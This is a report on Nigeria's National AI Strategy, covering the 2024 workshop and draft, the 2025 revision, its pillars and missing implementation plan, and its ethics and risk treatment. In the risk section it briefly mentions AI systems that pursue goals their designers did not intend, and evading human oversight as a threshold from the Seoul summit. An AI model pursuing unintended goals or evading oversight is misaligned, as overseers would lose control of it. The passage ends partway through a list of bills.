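# Nigeria's 2024 draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy

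## How the strategy was written, from the April 2024 workshop to the 2025 text

Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the federal government's plan for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa's most populous country. It comes from the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE, or simply the Ministry), and there are two versions of it. The August 2024 draft, FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), bears the word DRAFT on its pages and covers the years 2024 to 2028. The September 2025 text, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is a revision for 2025 to 2029. (NCAIR is the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a government centre that hosts the document on its website.)

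Neither version is law. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert and the group AI Safety Nigeria, describes the strategy as non-binding and notes that Nigeria has no AI act. Companies' enforceable duties come from general statutes, such as the Data Protection Act of 2023, and from sector regulators, such as the central bank.

### The institutions and two earlier starts

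Bosun Tijani has headed the Ministry since August 2023. The Ministry oversees the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the government's information technology policy. NITDA in turn oversees NCAIR, which the government set up in November 2020 to work on AI, robotics, drones and connected devices. NCAIR had a much larger role in the text than in the workshop. The draft's last page gives an NCAIR address for comments, and the credits of the September 2025 text name two people: Tijani for "conceptualisation" and NCAIR's national director, Olubunmi Ajala, for "modelling".

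The government had already tried once to develop a national AI policy, in 2022, when NITDA called for contributions. The draft's reference list includes an August 2022 newspaper column by Fom Gyem on that planned policy. The Ministry still calls its own strategy "inaugural" in the draft.

Tijani started again in 2023 by looking for people to write the strategy. A Ministry white paper that year described using publication data and machine learning to find AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world. This is a sensible way to find a diaspora, but it finds people who publish papers on AI, a narrower group than the people a national AI policy will affect. The eventual list of contributors leans toward such researchers. In October 2023 the Ministry's overall strategic plan included the AI strategy among its commitments.

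### Four days in Abuja

The workshop took place in Abuja, the capital, from 15 to 18 April 2024. FMCIDE's *Ministry's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop to Attract 120 Experts* announced it as a gathering of 120 researchers, practitioners, technology companies and civil society groups, supported by Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. Later accounts give similar figures but describe the attendees differently. FMCIDE's *#WeekInReview* (2024) reported "over 120 stakeholders" from all over the world. In NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), the preface mentions about 120 Nigerian experts from the country and the diaspora, while Tijani's message mentions Nigerian and international experts.

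The Ministry said it would use human-centred design, a method that starts with the needs of the people a product or policy will affect, whom the announcement identified as "Nigerian citizens and communities". But at the opening, according to FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Declares Artificial Intelligence Workshop Open* (2024), the minister, Tijani, challenged participants to look beyond a strategy for Nigeria or even Africa and ask what good AI would look like for the whole world. Tijani also predicted that national approaches to AI, then far apart, would converge within four or five years. The Ministry's permanent secretary, Faruk Yabo, focused on Nigeria, asking for a plan that officials could carry out and that took account of the country's cultural values and national security.

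The sessions alternated between plenaries and parallel breakout groups. Participants first looked at what other countries had done and at Nigeria's own strengths and weaknesses. They then worked on a national vision and on goals, and from there on concrete initiatives and a roadmap for carrying them out. For the later steps the organisers split them into eight working groups, or "syndicates", which presented their results at the end. Techeconomy's *Highlights from National AI Strategy Workshop* (2024) gives the subjects:

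- ethics and social impact
- infrastructure and ecosystem
- talent and workforce development
- research and innovation
- adoption and sector focus
- policy and governance
- international collaboration and engagement
- safety and regulations

Most of these subjects reappear in the five "pillars" of the Ministry's draft: infrastructure, ecosystem, adoption, ethics and governance. Safety had its own working group but does not have its own pillar.

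The Ministry said it wanted the workshop to produce a draft setting out policies, investments, a roadmap and governance structures. Four days is short for that much work, and the participants produced raw material rather than a draft. The access dates in the draft's references cluster on 12 and 13 June 2024, so someone was gathering evidence for the text about eight weeks after the workshop. The draft's acknowledgements single out Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria, a Lagos-based AI training and research organisation, along with NITDA and two other public bodies, for help in producing it.

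### Who took part

The September 2025 text ends with a numbered list of contributors to what the Ministry calls the stakeholder consultation process. The list has 151 entries for 150 people because Olubayo Adekanmbi, the head of Data Science Nigeria, appears twice.

About a third of them are academics. About 25 list a Nigerian university as their affiliation, from Ahmadu Bello and Bayero in the north to Lagos and Covenant in the south-west. About as many list a university or research institute abroad, so the white paper's search for people in the diaspora seems to have worked. They include David Adelani of University College London, Damian Eke of Nottingham and Philip Ogunbona of Wollongong in Australia.

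The large foreign technology companies are well represented too:

| Organisation | Contributors listed |
|---|---|
| Data Science Nigeria | 9 |
| Huawei | 7 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Google | 2 |

The five foreign companies together account for 22 people, roughly one in seven, compared with three from NITDA. Civil society has fewer people on the list than the companies. The list includes the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, the Global Center on AI Governance, and two people from Luminate, which is a funder. Several journalists and broadcasters also appear, along with banks and startups. No trade union is listed, although in the draft the Ministry names job losses as a reason people might resist AI.

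The number of people listed from an organisation is only a rough guide to its influence on the strategy. The list has more names than the usual figure for workshop participants, so it probably mixes people who came to Abuja with people who commented later. It does not distinguish those who wrote a chapter from those who sent an email, or assign anyone to a working group. It is therefore unclear whether the seven people from Huawei shaped the infrastructure pillar or only attended the discussions.

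At the workshop's opening, Tijani thanked Luminate, Google, Meta, Microsoft, UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme as co-sponsors. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would sell into the market the strategy was meant to create, thus helped pay for the meeting that began it, and their staff also contributed to the text. The Ministry did not name Huawei or Amazon as sponsors, though the two companies had ten contributors between them.

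The draft's wording also gives mixed evidence about whether its sponsors influenced it. In the introduction, the Ministry summarises *AI Sprinters*, a Google report for developing countries, and writes that the report's four considerations will help "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The report's first recommendation is the complete adoption of "cloud-first" policies, meaning that governments should rent computing over the internet, a service Google sells, before they consider buying their own. Yet the draft's infrastructure pillar calls for national computing centres and prefers domestically produced hardware and software, partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology. If the sponsors were trying to create a market for their own services, they did not get everything they wanted. Different groups may also have written different chapters without anyone reconciling them.

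### From the draft to the published text

The Ministry released the draft in early August 2024, on 3 August according to one commentator. It was visibly unfinished. The page headed "Foreword" is blank. One sentence gives 2024 as the year Nigeria enacted its data protection law, and the next gives the correct year, 2023. The last page invites "feedback and input" by email but sets no deadline.

Public comment and expert review then ran to January 2025. In its two-year review, NCAIR describes this stage as a wider process of consultation, refinement and technical review that turned the draft into a credible national framework. NCAIR ran the process, however, and the reference list gives some reason to temper its view. The last 44 references in the September 2025 text are the draft's last 43, in the same order and with the same June 2024 access dates, plus one new entry for a private AI governance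 network. A reference list is a crude measure of revision, and the text could have changed substantially while the references stayed the same. But the list suggests that the revision did not include a return to the literature, although AI had advanced considerably over the year. This report discusses the changes in content alongside the strategy's pillars.

On 15 April 2025, a year to the day after the workshop opened, Tijani announced the strategy in Lagos at the unveiling of the Nigeria AI Collective, a network meant to support its implementation (Nairametrics, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, 2025). The finished text came out five months later, on 19 September 2025. Its five-year period starts and ends a year later than the draft's, which suggests that the Ministry moved the dates to make up for the time spent on revision.

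Because the strategy was released in stages, sources date it differently. *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives 2024 as the year of publication, which is correct only for the draft. NCAIR counts from the workshop, so it celebrated two years of the strategy in April 2026, seven months after the final text appeared. Any description of the strategy's contents therefore needs a date to show which version it refers to.

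### Did the National Assembly approve it?

In March 2026, Techeconomy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) reported that Tijani had confirmed at a conference in Lagos that the strategy was ready for rollout. "It is no longer a draft; it is a fully developed strategy," he said. According to the article, the National Assembly, Nigeria's federal parliament, was expected to give final approval in the coming weeks.

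The Assembly does not appear to have ever taken up the strategy. Buza and Taha's survey of AI measures before parliament as of July 2026 lists a good number of bills but not the strategy. In the two-year review, published in April 2026, a month after the Lagos speech, both Tijani's message and the preface treat the strategy as already in operation and do not mention parliament. That same month, Nigeria's national contact point filed an entry on the strategy with the OECD, the intergovernmental body that keeps a public register of AI policies. The entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), gives September 2025 as the date of publication.

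The March report may have attached a separate bill's timetable to the strategy. Its direct quotes from Tijani are about the strategy being finished and do not mention the Assembly. The expected approval appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, next to a claim that the strategy would supply "legal and regulatory backing", which is what a statute does. That same month, ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations* reported that the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which would regulate high-risk AI, was expected to pass by the end of March. The bill missed that date and was still weeks away on 9 July, according to the headline of THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). Tijani could also have meant what the article says and then not pursued the approval.

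The March report is compatible with the sources that date the strategy to 2025. Buza and Taha write that Nigeria "adopted" its strategy and also that it is non-binding. Both can be true if "adopted" means that the responsible ministry finished the document and published it as government policy. A vote in the Assembly might have given the strategy more standing, but the Ministry published the text and began to act on it without waiting for one.

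With this route, the strategy depends on the Ministry's continued interest, and a new minister could shelve it without repealing anything. Tijani still held the post on 3 November 2026, when Jeremiah (2026), in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*, reported a speech in which Tijani named "policy and institutions" as one of five foundations a country needs to benefit from AI.

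## The five pillars and the missing implementation plan

FMCIDE's August 2024 draft opens its plan with a one-sentence vision. Nigeria should become "a global leader" in using AI, and should get there by innovating in a responsible and inclusive way. Three objectives follow, each with three sub-goals:

- **Economic growth and competitiveness:** raise productivity in farming, manufacturing and services, create new industries and jobs, and attract foreign investment.
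- **Social development and inclusion:** improve access to health care, education and financial services, tackle problems such as poverty and climate change, and give citizens the skills to take part.
- **Technological advancement and leadership:** build Nigerian expertise, set up ethical and regulatory frameworks, and become a regional and global leader.

To reach these objectives the draft has five pillars, which contain 32 numbered measures by count:

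| Pillar | Measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Building foundational AI infrastructure | 4 |
| 2. Building and sustaining a world-class AI ecosystem | 7 |
| 3. Accelerating AI adoption and sector transformation | 12 |
| 4. Ensuring responsible and ethical AI development | 5 |
| 5. Developing a robust AI governance framework | 4 |

The infrastructure pillar looks like a late addition. A chart near the end of the draft still shows a different set of five pillars, which starts with the ecosystem and has none for infrastructure. The introduction to the ethics pillar also uses the number from that chart, "Pillar 3". If computing got its own pillar late in the drafting, that may explain why the pillar's measures are so brief.

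### Nigeria's starting position

In the draft, the Ministry acknowledges that Nigeria is far from global leadership in AI. Nigeria ranked 103rd of 193 countries in the 2023 government AI readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, with a sizeable gap in data and infrastructure. It ranked 61st of 62 in the Global AI Index, which compares countries on investment, innovation and implementation. It also came last of 25 in a Tufts University index, though that index covers only the leading AI-producing countries.

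Nigeria's average internet download speed in April 2024 was about 35 megabits per second, against a world average of 93. The Ministry calls meeting the National Broadband Plan's targets critical, but those targets, 25 megabits per second in cities and 10 in rural areas, are lower than the average it presents as a problem. According to the draft, Nigeria also collects little data, many datasets are inaccurate or incomplete, and organisations keep their own repositories in different formats.

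The draft also includes the Boston Consulting Group's classification of national AI ambitions. A "national enabler" uses AI mainly to improve living standards and retrain its workers, a "specialist" develops one kind of expertise to sell abroad, and an "industry leader" aims to lead the world in all areas of AI. The Ministry does not say which Nigeria wants to be. The draft's vision fits an industry leader, but the rankings and most of the measures fit a national enabler.

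### Infrastructure

The first pillar's main proposal is to build national high-performance computing (HPC) centres, where many processors work together on large calculations. Researchers, startups and businesses could use them. The government would also support AI hardware and software, preferably made in Nigeria, and seek "pioneer status", a tax holiday for new industries, for AI. The Ministry hopes the tax holiday would draw investment into HPC data centres and edge computing stations, which process data close to where people use it.

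The remaining measure is for "AI clusters" that run on clean energy and take less than half of their power from the national grid. In an appendix, the Ministry describes frequent power cuts and high energy prices, particularly since the government removed the fuel subsidy in 2023, and it wants to leave enough electricity for households. The rule helps households more than the clusters, because a cluster could obey it and still take 49% of its power from a grid that often fails. Its operator would then need spare capacity or batteries, or would have to stop work during a power cut.

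None of the four measures would speed up ordinary internet connections. The only network the draft proposes to build, under the third pillar, would serve research and educational institutions. The Ministry may have left ordinary connections to the separate broadband plan.

### Ecosystem and adoption

Most of the second pillar consists of new organisations and programmes that would bring people together:

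- a Sustainable Applied AI Partnership Platform, where universities, companies, government and civil society would develop commercially viable products
- an AI Synergy Alliance with leading research institutions and companies around the world
- a Nigerian AI Partnership for Commercialisation Excellence, to help researchers find entrepreneurs and investors
- a talent transfer programme, with incentives for foreign experts to work in Nigeria
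- accelerators for AI startups
- centres of excellence, which would develop AI for particular sectors, train people and provide computing resources
- an annual national AI conference

The proposals overlap a lot. The partnership platform and the commercialisation partnership would both bring university research to market, and the third pillar adds a "tripartite" programme linking research institutions, businesses and the government for much the same purpose. Some bodies have two names. The alliance, for example, appears as the "AI Synergy Alliance/National AI Collaboration Office", although an alliance and a government office are different things with different costs. According to the appendix, the workshop's groups presented their ideas to each other partly to avoid duplication, but either this failed or nobody merged the results afterwards.

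The third pillar, on adoption, is the largest. It starts with "lighthouse" projects, which would demonstrate uses of AI in government and in sectors such as agriculture, health care and finance. Roadmaps would then guide adoption in each industry. These roadmaps have yet to be written, and the draft does not assign them to the ministries that run the sectors. The pillar also covers skills programmes, a research fund, the research and education network, incentives for adoption, annual summits and hackathons, and a grant competition for environmental uses of AI.

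Two of its twelve measures deal with data. Each sector would adopt internationally recognised quality standards, and an Open Data Initiative would encourage public bodies and companies to work together on data. Each measure gets only one sentence of explanation, which is too little for something the Ministry calls fundamental. Agencies that don't share their databases usually have reasons, such as privacy law, the cost of cleaning up the records or the influence that comes with controlling them, and the draft neither requires them to share nor rewards them for it.

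The fourth and fifth pillars, on responsible and ethical AI and on governance, add nine measures, including an ethics expert group and a regulator.

### The empty page

After the pillars comes a page titled "Implementation Plan". It has four headings:

- Governance Structure and Coordination Mechanisms
- Key Milestones and Timelines
- Monitoring and Evaluation Framework
- Resource allocation and funding mechanisms

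There is no text under any of them. The foreword and a later page for a "call to action" are also blank. Those two gaps do little harm, but the missing plan is serious by the Ministry's own standard. The Ministry writes in the introduction that a national strategy needs "accountable indicators, measurable objectives, and investment targets". It also lists Nigeria's track record in carrying out projects among the barriers to AI.

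Some of the missing material may have existed. According to the appendix, the workshop's groups worked out resource needs and timelines for their initiatives and drew up a roadmap for each pillar, with performance indicators and people responsible for specific initiatives. The Ministry may have found this work too rough to publish after a four-day workshop, or may not yet have agreed on it with the bodies that would have to carry it out and fund it. A draft for public comment can reasonably leave some dates open. But with the whole plan missing, people could comment only on what the government hoped to do, and not on whether a budget was realistic or the right agency was in charge. Outside experts might have helped most with those questions.

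The HPC centres show how much is missing:

| Question | Answer in the August 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Who builds them? | No body named |
| How many, and where? | No number or location |
| By when? | No date for the centres; a diagram gives five years for all initiatives |
| At what cost? | No figure |
| How is success measured? | "Affordable" computing, with no price, capacity or number of users |

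These details would determine what kind of centres Nigeria got. A public body such as Galaxy Backbone, the government's network and data centre company, could give university researchers free time on the machines, while a private operator would need to charge the researchers or someone else. Timing matters because processors that are "cutting-edge" in the first year of a strategy are ordinary by the fifth. The budget would also be hard to fix in naira because advanced processors are imported and, according to the appendix, the naira lost over 70% of its value against the dollar in a year.

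The pillar has a deadline for one outcome, more private investment in AI infrastructure within three years, but Nigeria could achieve that without building any national centres.

### What changed in the September 2025 text

The revision kept the draft's structure. The OECD register's entry on the September 2025 text, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*, has the same three goals and five pillars, and it still includes HPC centres and clean-energy clusters. Apart from the later dates, the main visible difference is the number of measures, or "implementation strategies". Buza and Taha give 34, two more than the count for the draft. The Ministry may have added two measures, or the two counts may treat some items differently.

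It is less clear whether the Ministry filled in the implementation plan. The OECD entry records that a monitoring mechanism exists but does not describe it, and notes that an evaluation is "foreseen". It also praises the strategy's measurable targets and cites two, on young people's AI skills and on unemployment. Both were already in the draft, and neither is about infrastructure or data. Buza and Taha's summary likewise mentions no budget or timetable for the measures.

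Entries 30 to 40 of the reference list are on page 69 of the draft and page 71 of the September 2025 text that NCAIR hosts, so the material before them grew by only about two pages. Those pages and the one that had been empty could hold a table of dates and responsible bodies, but not a detailed plan for 34 measures unless the Ministry cut a good deal elsewhere.

Officials have also said that the details are still to come. According to Tech and Biz, NITDA's director general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, told a workshop in Abuja that Nigeria was moving from making policy to carrying out the strategy, and that the next phase would bring guidelines and regulatory frameworks.

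The treatment of data remained general. Chukwuyere Izuogu (2026), in *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, finds that the September 2025 text acknowledges the Data Protection Act but does not give enough detail on how it applies to AI. Izuogu is a lawyer who took part in the consultation and is listed in the strategy as a contributor. The lack of detail affects open data because agencies collected much of their data for other purposes. Izuogu wants organisations to document whether training an AI system is compatible with the original purpose before they reuse personal data. Without such a rule, cautious officials have good reason to refuse to share data.

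### Delivery on computing and data

By April 2026 the new computing capacity was coming from private companies. In its two-year review, NCAIR (2026) lists a $22 million Equinix data centre in Lagos, a $250 million, 100-megawatt campus by Kasi Cloud, the first phase of a $235 million centre by the telephone company MTN, and a planned AI cloud service by BCN and Zadara. It lists no national HPC centre or clean-energy cluster. The review is selective, but it is unlikely to have omitted a national computing centre.

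The private data centres fit the draft's goal of attracting investment, though the strategy may have had little to do with them. MTN completed the first phase of its centre by July 2025, before the final text came out, and in the review Tijani cautions against attributing every activity to the strategy. The centres also don't replace the affordable access that the draft promised researchers and startups, since a university still needs funding to use them.

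Events have been easier to deliver. NCAIR counts more than ten national AI conferences and more than 15 hackathons. The government has also announced six research clusters, worth ₦12 billion, for up to 36 professors and more than 200 other researchers. In the review, these clusters come closest to the draft's centres of excellence, but they cover the digital economy in general, and the announcement does not show that they are operating.

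The public data problem in the draft remained two years later. In June 2026, *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions* (Eleanya, 2026) reported that eight major government agencies hold some of the country's most valuable datasets on citizens in separate databases, with little sharing between them. There has been more progress in collecting new data. NCAIR counts over 6,000 hours of recorded speech, including about 2,500 hours in four Nigerian languages from the Africa Voices project. These recordings are valuable for speech technology, but they don't help a health or tax service that needs records from another agency.

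The government also launched N-ATLAS, an open-source language model for Nigerian languages, which NCAIR describes as Africa's first government-backed model of its kind. It is probably the best-known product of this period, but the draft's 32 measures did not include a national language model.

Nigeria's rankings have improved more clearly than its public infrastructure. The country rose from 103rd in the 2023 Oxford Insights index to 72nd in the 2025 edition, where it placed fourth in sub-Saharan Africa. NCAIR links the rise to progress in governance and policy direction, among other things. If that is right, publishing a strategy could have helped Nigeria climb without any new computing centres or shared databases.

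In July 2026 the minister, Tijani, welcomed another favourable assessment, the International Monetary Fund's naming of Nigeria as a leading African AI economy. He called it an encouraging signal of the country's readiness (Whitehead, 2026, *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy*). The assessment compares Nigeria only with other African countries, so Nigeria could still be far behind the world's leaders.

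BusinessDay journalist Folake Balogun reports that a third assessment, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, found impressive implementation in Nigeria, including multilingual models, but a lack of committed financing. Funding was one of the four headings the Ministry had left empty in August 2024.

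## How the draft treats ethics, safety and risk

FMCIDE's August 2024 draft deals with the harms AI might cause mainly in three places: the fourth pillar, on ethics, the fifth pillar, on governance, and a chapter on risk. Most of the nine measures in the two pillars would produce a document or a new body:

| Measure | Purpose | Would it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethics Expert Group | Advise on ethical principles and their use | No, if it only advises |
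| National AI ethical principles | State the values AI should respect | No, if voluntary |
| Ethics assessment framework | Evaluate AI projects before and after deployment | Probably, to compel private companies |
| Foresight study | Estimate job losses and effects on inequality | No |
| Legislative reforms | Protect workers and widen access to technology | Yes |
| National AI principles | State the values AI should respect | No, if voluntary |
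| AI governance regulator | Enforce the principles, review uses of AI, settle disputes | Yes, for independence and binding powers |
| National AI policy framework | Guide the design and use of AI | No, if voluntary |
| National AI risk management framework | Set out how to find and reduce safety and security risks | No, if voluntary |

The Ministry labels only the legislative reforms as a matter for lawmakers. Most of the other proposals would need legislation only if the government wants to compel people rather than advise them.

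### The ethics and governance measures

The AI Ethics Expert Group (AIEEG) would bring together people from universities, companies, government and civil society. The draft also calls it the National AI Ethics Commission. The group would offer "independent and objective advice" and oversee how organisations develop and deploy AI. A minister can appoint advisers by letter, but oversight is harder because the group would need the power to demand information from companies, which the draft doesn't mention.

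The ethical principles are meant to reflect Nigerian values. Most of the ten the Ministry suggests are familiar, such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. The list also includes "decoloniality", which usually means undoing patterns of power left by colonial rule, and "solidarity", which means sharing benefits and burdens, especially with people who are worse off. The draft defines neither term, but its introduction argues that locally developed AI suits African problems better than "externally imposed models" and could help rebalance power.

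Decoloniality could require a hospital to show that a foreign diagnostic system works on Nigerian patients, or a foreign company to pay for the Nigerian speech recordings it trains on. An official assessing a project would need to know which requirement applies. The fifth pillar proposes a second set of principles, also meant to express Nigeria's core values, without explaining how the two sets would differ.

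The ethics assessment is potentially the strongest measure in the fourth pillar because it would come before deployment, when a harmful project is easiest to stop. But the Ministry does not specify who would carry it out, which projects it would cover or what would happen to a project that failed it.

The government could start with its own purchases by having NITDA ask for an ethics assessment when federal institutions seek its approval to buy AI systems. According to Buza and Taha, they have needed that approval since February 2025 for systems worth ₦10 million or more. A directive under the Data Protection Act, in effect since September 2025, already places a partial equivalent on private companies by requiring impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data, including automated decisions. Organisations deploying AI must also test it in a low-risk setting, monitor it afterwards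 and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough.

The foresight study would identify the industries and jobs most exposed to automation, estimate how many people could lose work and examine groups with little access to technology. Nigeria needs such a study because the draft relies on a global forecast of 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created over five years. The legislative reforms would then introduce retraining, unemployment benefits, job sharing and shorter working hours. These proposals are among the most concrete in either pillar, though they are also among the most expensive.

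The regulator would check compliance with the principles, review particular uses of AI and rule on disputes. The Ministry calls it independent, but also describes it as a "cross-functional AI governance group", which sounds more like a committee of existing agencies. The regulator's oversight role would overlap with the ethics group's.

The September 2025 text keeps the ethics group, the assessment, the independent regulator and the risk framework, according to the OECD entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*. In August 2026, Buza and Taha still described the ethics group as one the government aimed to establish.

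### The NIST framework and the missing word "safe"

For a method of managing risk, the Ministry turned to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, and set the policies and resources for dealing with them. This function supports the other three.
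- **Map:** establish what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks, using numbers where possible.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most and act on them, which can mean not using the system.

A bank that wants AI to decide on loans, for example, would map who applies and how a wrong decision could hurt them. It would measure whether the system wrongly rejects women more often than men, and manage the problem by adding human review, or by retraining or dropping the system. Governing would include giving a named manager the authority to choose among these options.

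The draft names the NIST framework's four functions but does not explain them. The subsection is called "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria", but it includes no Nigerian examples and does not assign tasks to any Nigerian body.

The Ministry also lists the traits of a trustworthy AI system and attributes them to NIST. NIST has seven, and the draft has six:

| NIST framework | August 2024 draft |
|---|---|
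| Valid and reliable | Validity and dependability |
| Safe | Missing |
| Secure and resilient | Security and resiliency |
| Accountable and transparent | Transparency and accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability and explicability |
| Privacy-enhanced | Improved privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness, with "zero negative biases" |

The draft's list of six traits omits "safe", which NIST uses to mean that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Security does not cover this, since a medical system that no hacker can enter may still recommend a lethal dose. The omission looks like a copying error, because the Ministry includes "technical robustness and safety" among its suggested ethical principles and wants its own risk framework to cover safety. But an agency that built a checklist from the six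 traits would leave safety out.

On fairness, NIST asks organisations to manage harmful bias, but the draft changes this to having no bias at all. Elsewhere in the draft, the Ministry cites a *Harvard Business Review* article for the claim that all AI systems have inherent bias. If that is right, no system could meet the draft's standard.

### Twenty-five risks from AI

The risk chapter sorts 25 risks into four categories:

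| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Economic | Job displacement; inability to quantify return on investment; loss of institutional knowledge; concentration of power; economic inequality; skill shortage |
| Ethical | Lack of value; value alignment; goal alignment; privacy; legal and regulatory challenges |
| Societal | Existential risks; misinformation and manipulation; over-reliance on AI; an "intelligent divide"; weaker human connection; damage to reputation; unintended consequences |
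| AI model | AI arms race; cybersecurity; model accuracy; statistical validity; data integrity; resilience and reliability; lack of transparency |

The first three categories come from the consultancy PwC, and most of the model risks match a list from a KPMG survey of executives. This helps explain why a national list includes return on investment, which mainly concerns companies. KPMG's list also included fairness, but the draft's 25 risks include neither fairness nor bias. The omission is strange because the Ministry elsewhere names bias as one of the main ethical concerns about AI in Nigeria.

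The draft then charts the risks by probability and impact, on scales that run to five. It credits the charts to its authors but does not explain how they scored the risks.

Three of the risks concern the most serious harms AI could cause. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Goal alignment risk is the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its designers did not intend. An AI arms race is a competition in which countries or companies neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The draft names and plots all three but does not define them or propose any countermeasures. It also lists goal alignment and value alignment separately without distinguishing them, and it puts the arms race among the technical faults of models, although it is a problem between governments or companies.

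Many of the other risks also lack definitions, but the pillars at least contain measures on jobs, skills and data. A country that does not build the most powerful AI systems could reasonably leave existential risk to international talks, and Nigeria was already taking part in them. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the draft mentions, and in May 2024 it joined 27 other jurisdictions in a declaration at the Seoul AI summit. According to Buza and Taha, the signatories committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps make biological or chemical weapons or evades human oversight. The draft came out less than three months later and does not mention Seoul. The Ministry could have asked NCAIR to follow the work on thresholds, which would have taken few resources.

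The draft's introduction also treats international competition differently from the risk chapter. The Ministry writes that countries with better strategies and enough investment will use AI "to win", citing *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 *Harvard International Review* article whose subtitle blames great-power competition for making AI existentially dangerous. The article may support the point that AI matters for national power, but the Ministry uses it to encourage competition and leaves out the warning in the article's title.

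### Six risks to the strategy itself

A second list covers a different subject, namely what could make the strategy fail:

| Risk to the strategy | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shortfall | Medium | High | High |
| Lack of skilled workers | Medium | High | High |
| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High |
| Slow adoption by companies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
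| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High |

Unlike the 25 AI risks, each of these has a description and some proposed remedies. For data breaches, for example, the Ministry suggests encryption, access controls and investment in cybersecurity.

The only risk the draft rates "extreme" is public distrust of AI because of bias and privacy violations. Bias is missing from the draft's list of harms, but appears in the list of risks as a threat to the strategy's popularity. In response, the draft proposes ethical principles, clear regulation and public campaigns "to promote trust in AI". Principles and regulation could make systems more trustworthy, but a campaign could raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it, such as a lender's AI that turns away good borrowers because of where they live.

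### Criticism from lawyers

Olumide Babalola, a Nigerian privacy and data protection lawyer, published a detailed response to the draft. He struggled to find a clear statement of its purpose, and argued that a national strategy should show how the government will allocate resources to its goals. His complaint about purpose is a little harsh, since the draft has a vision and three objectives, but he is right about resources, because the implementation plan was blank.

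Babalola also found too little commitment to privacy and other rights. He correctly pointed out that the draft mentions human rights only three times and the Nigerian constitution not at all. He also noted that privacy appears among the ethics pillar's expected outcomes but not among its suggested principles. The draft is somewhat better on privacy than he acknowledged, because the suggestions include responsible data governance, and an earlier list of guiding principles covers privacy, consent and collecting no more data than necessary.

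Babalola's strongest objection concerns the Data Protection Act 2023. The Ministry writes that the Act "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts". Babalola replied that section 37 restricts decisions made by automated processing without human involvement, a common use of AI. Buza and Taha likewise write that the Act lets people object to such decisions, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank customer refused a loan by an algorithm may therefore already have rights that the draft overlooks.

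The draft connects the Nigeria Data Protection Act to AI through limits on data collection, the right to correct or erase data, security and transparency. But it leaves out automated decisions, where the Act applies to AI most directly. Nigeria's data protection regulator now presents the Act as part of AI governance. *Ethics, Regulation, and Responsible AI in Nigeria* (Mahmud, 2026), presented at a national AI summit on behalf of the regulator's head, covers impact assessments and people's rights over automated decisions.

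Babalola questioned the cost of a new AI regulator when the government had not properly funded the data protection commission. He thought it would be cheaper to give the job to NCAIR, but NCAIR exists to promote AI and might be slow to restrict it. The Ministry kept the independent regulator in the September 2025 text.

A study of Nigerian lawyers by Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, found similar worries about enforcement. The researchers invited about 400 lawyers in a WhatsApp group to fill in an online questionnaire, and 27 did so between February and June 2024. They also held a focus group in December 2024 with seven lawyers from finance, insurance and other companies.

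The participants worried about biased systems, leaks of personal data, job losses and weak enforcement. Many doubted that regulators understood AI well enough to control it. They wanted human oversight and rules that fit Nigerian conditions instead of copies of foreign ones. In the focus group, a lawyer at a financial technology company said the company relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy for it. Another participant said fraud detection tools sometimes flagged legitimate transactions because nobody had adapted them to local patterns. Most participants still thought AI could be useful with the right safeguards.

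This is weak evidence about the draft itself. The questionnaires closed before the Ministry released the draft, and the focus group's questions were about AI governance in general. About 7% of the invited lawyers replied, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to reply. The paper's text and summary table also attribute some of the same remarks to different participants. The findings are more useful as a list of problems that lawyers see at work. Several of these problems, such as companies using AI without a policy, would need more than voluntary principles to fix.

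### A high ranking without an AI law

Nigeria did much better in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, placing 38th in the world and first in Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index, also has someone on the strategy's list of contributors. The index's first edition, in 2024, looked at government policies, government action and the work of groups outside government. A country can do well on such measures without a dedicated AI law, especially if it has an active data protection regulator and many civil society groups.

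The ranking is also relative. Buza and Taha found no comprehensive AI law in Nigeria or in the eight other African countries they compared it with, including Kenya, Egypt and South Africa. Nigeria can therefore lead the continent on responsible AI even though its lawyers have good reason to complain about enforcement.

As of July 2026, Buza and Taha counted three main AI bills before the National Assembly:

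- **SB 731**, introduced in the Senate in February 2025, would create a National AI Commission to regulate AI.
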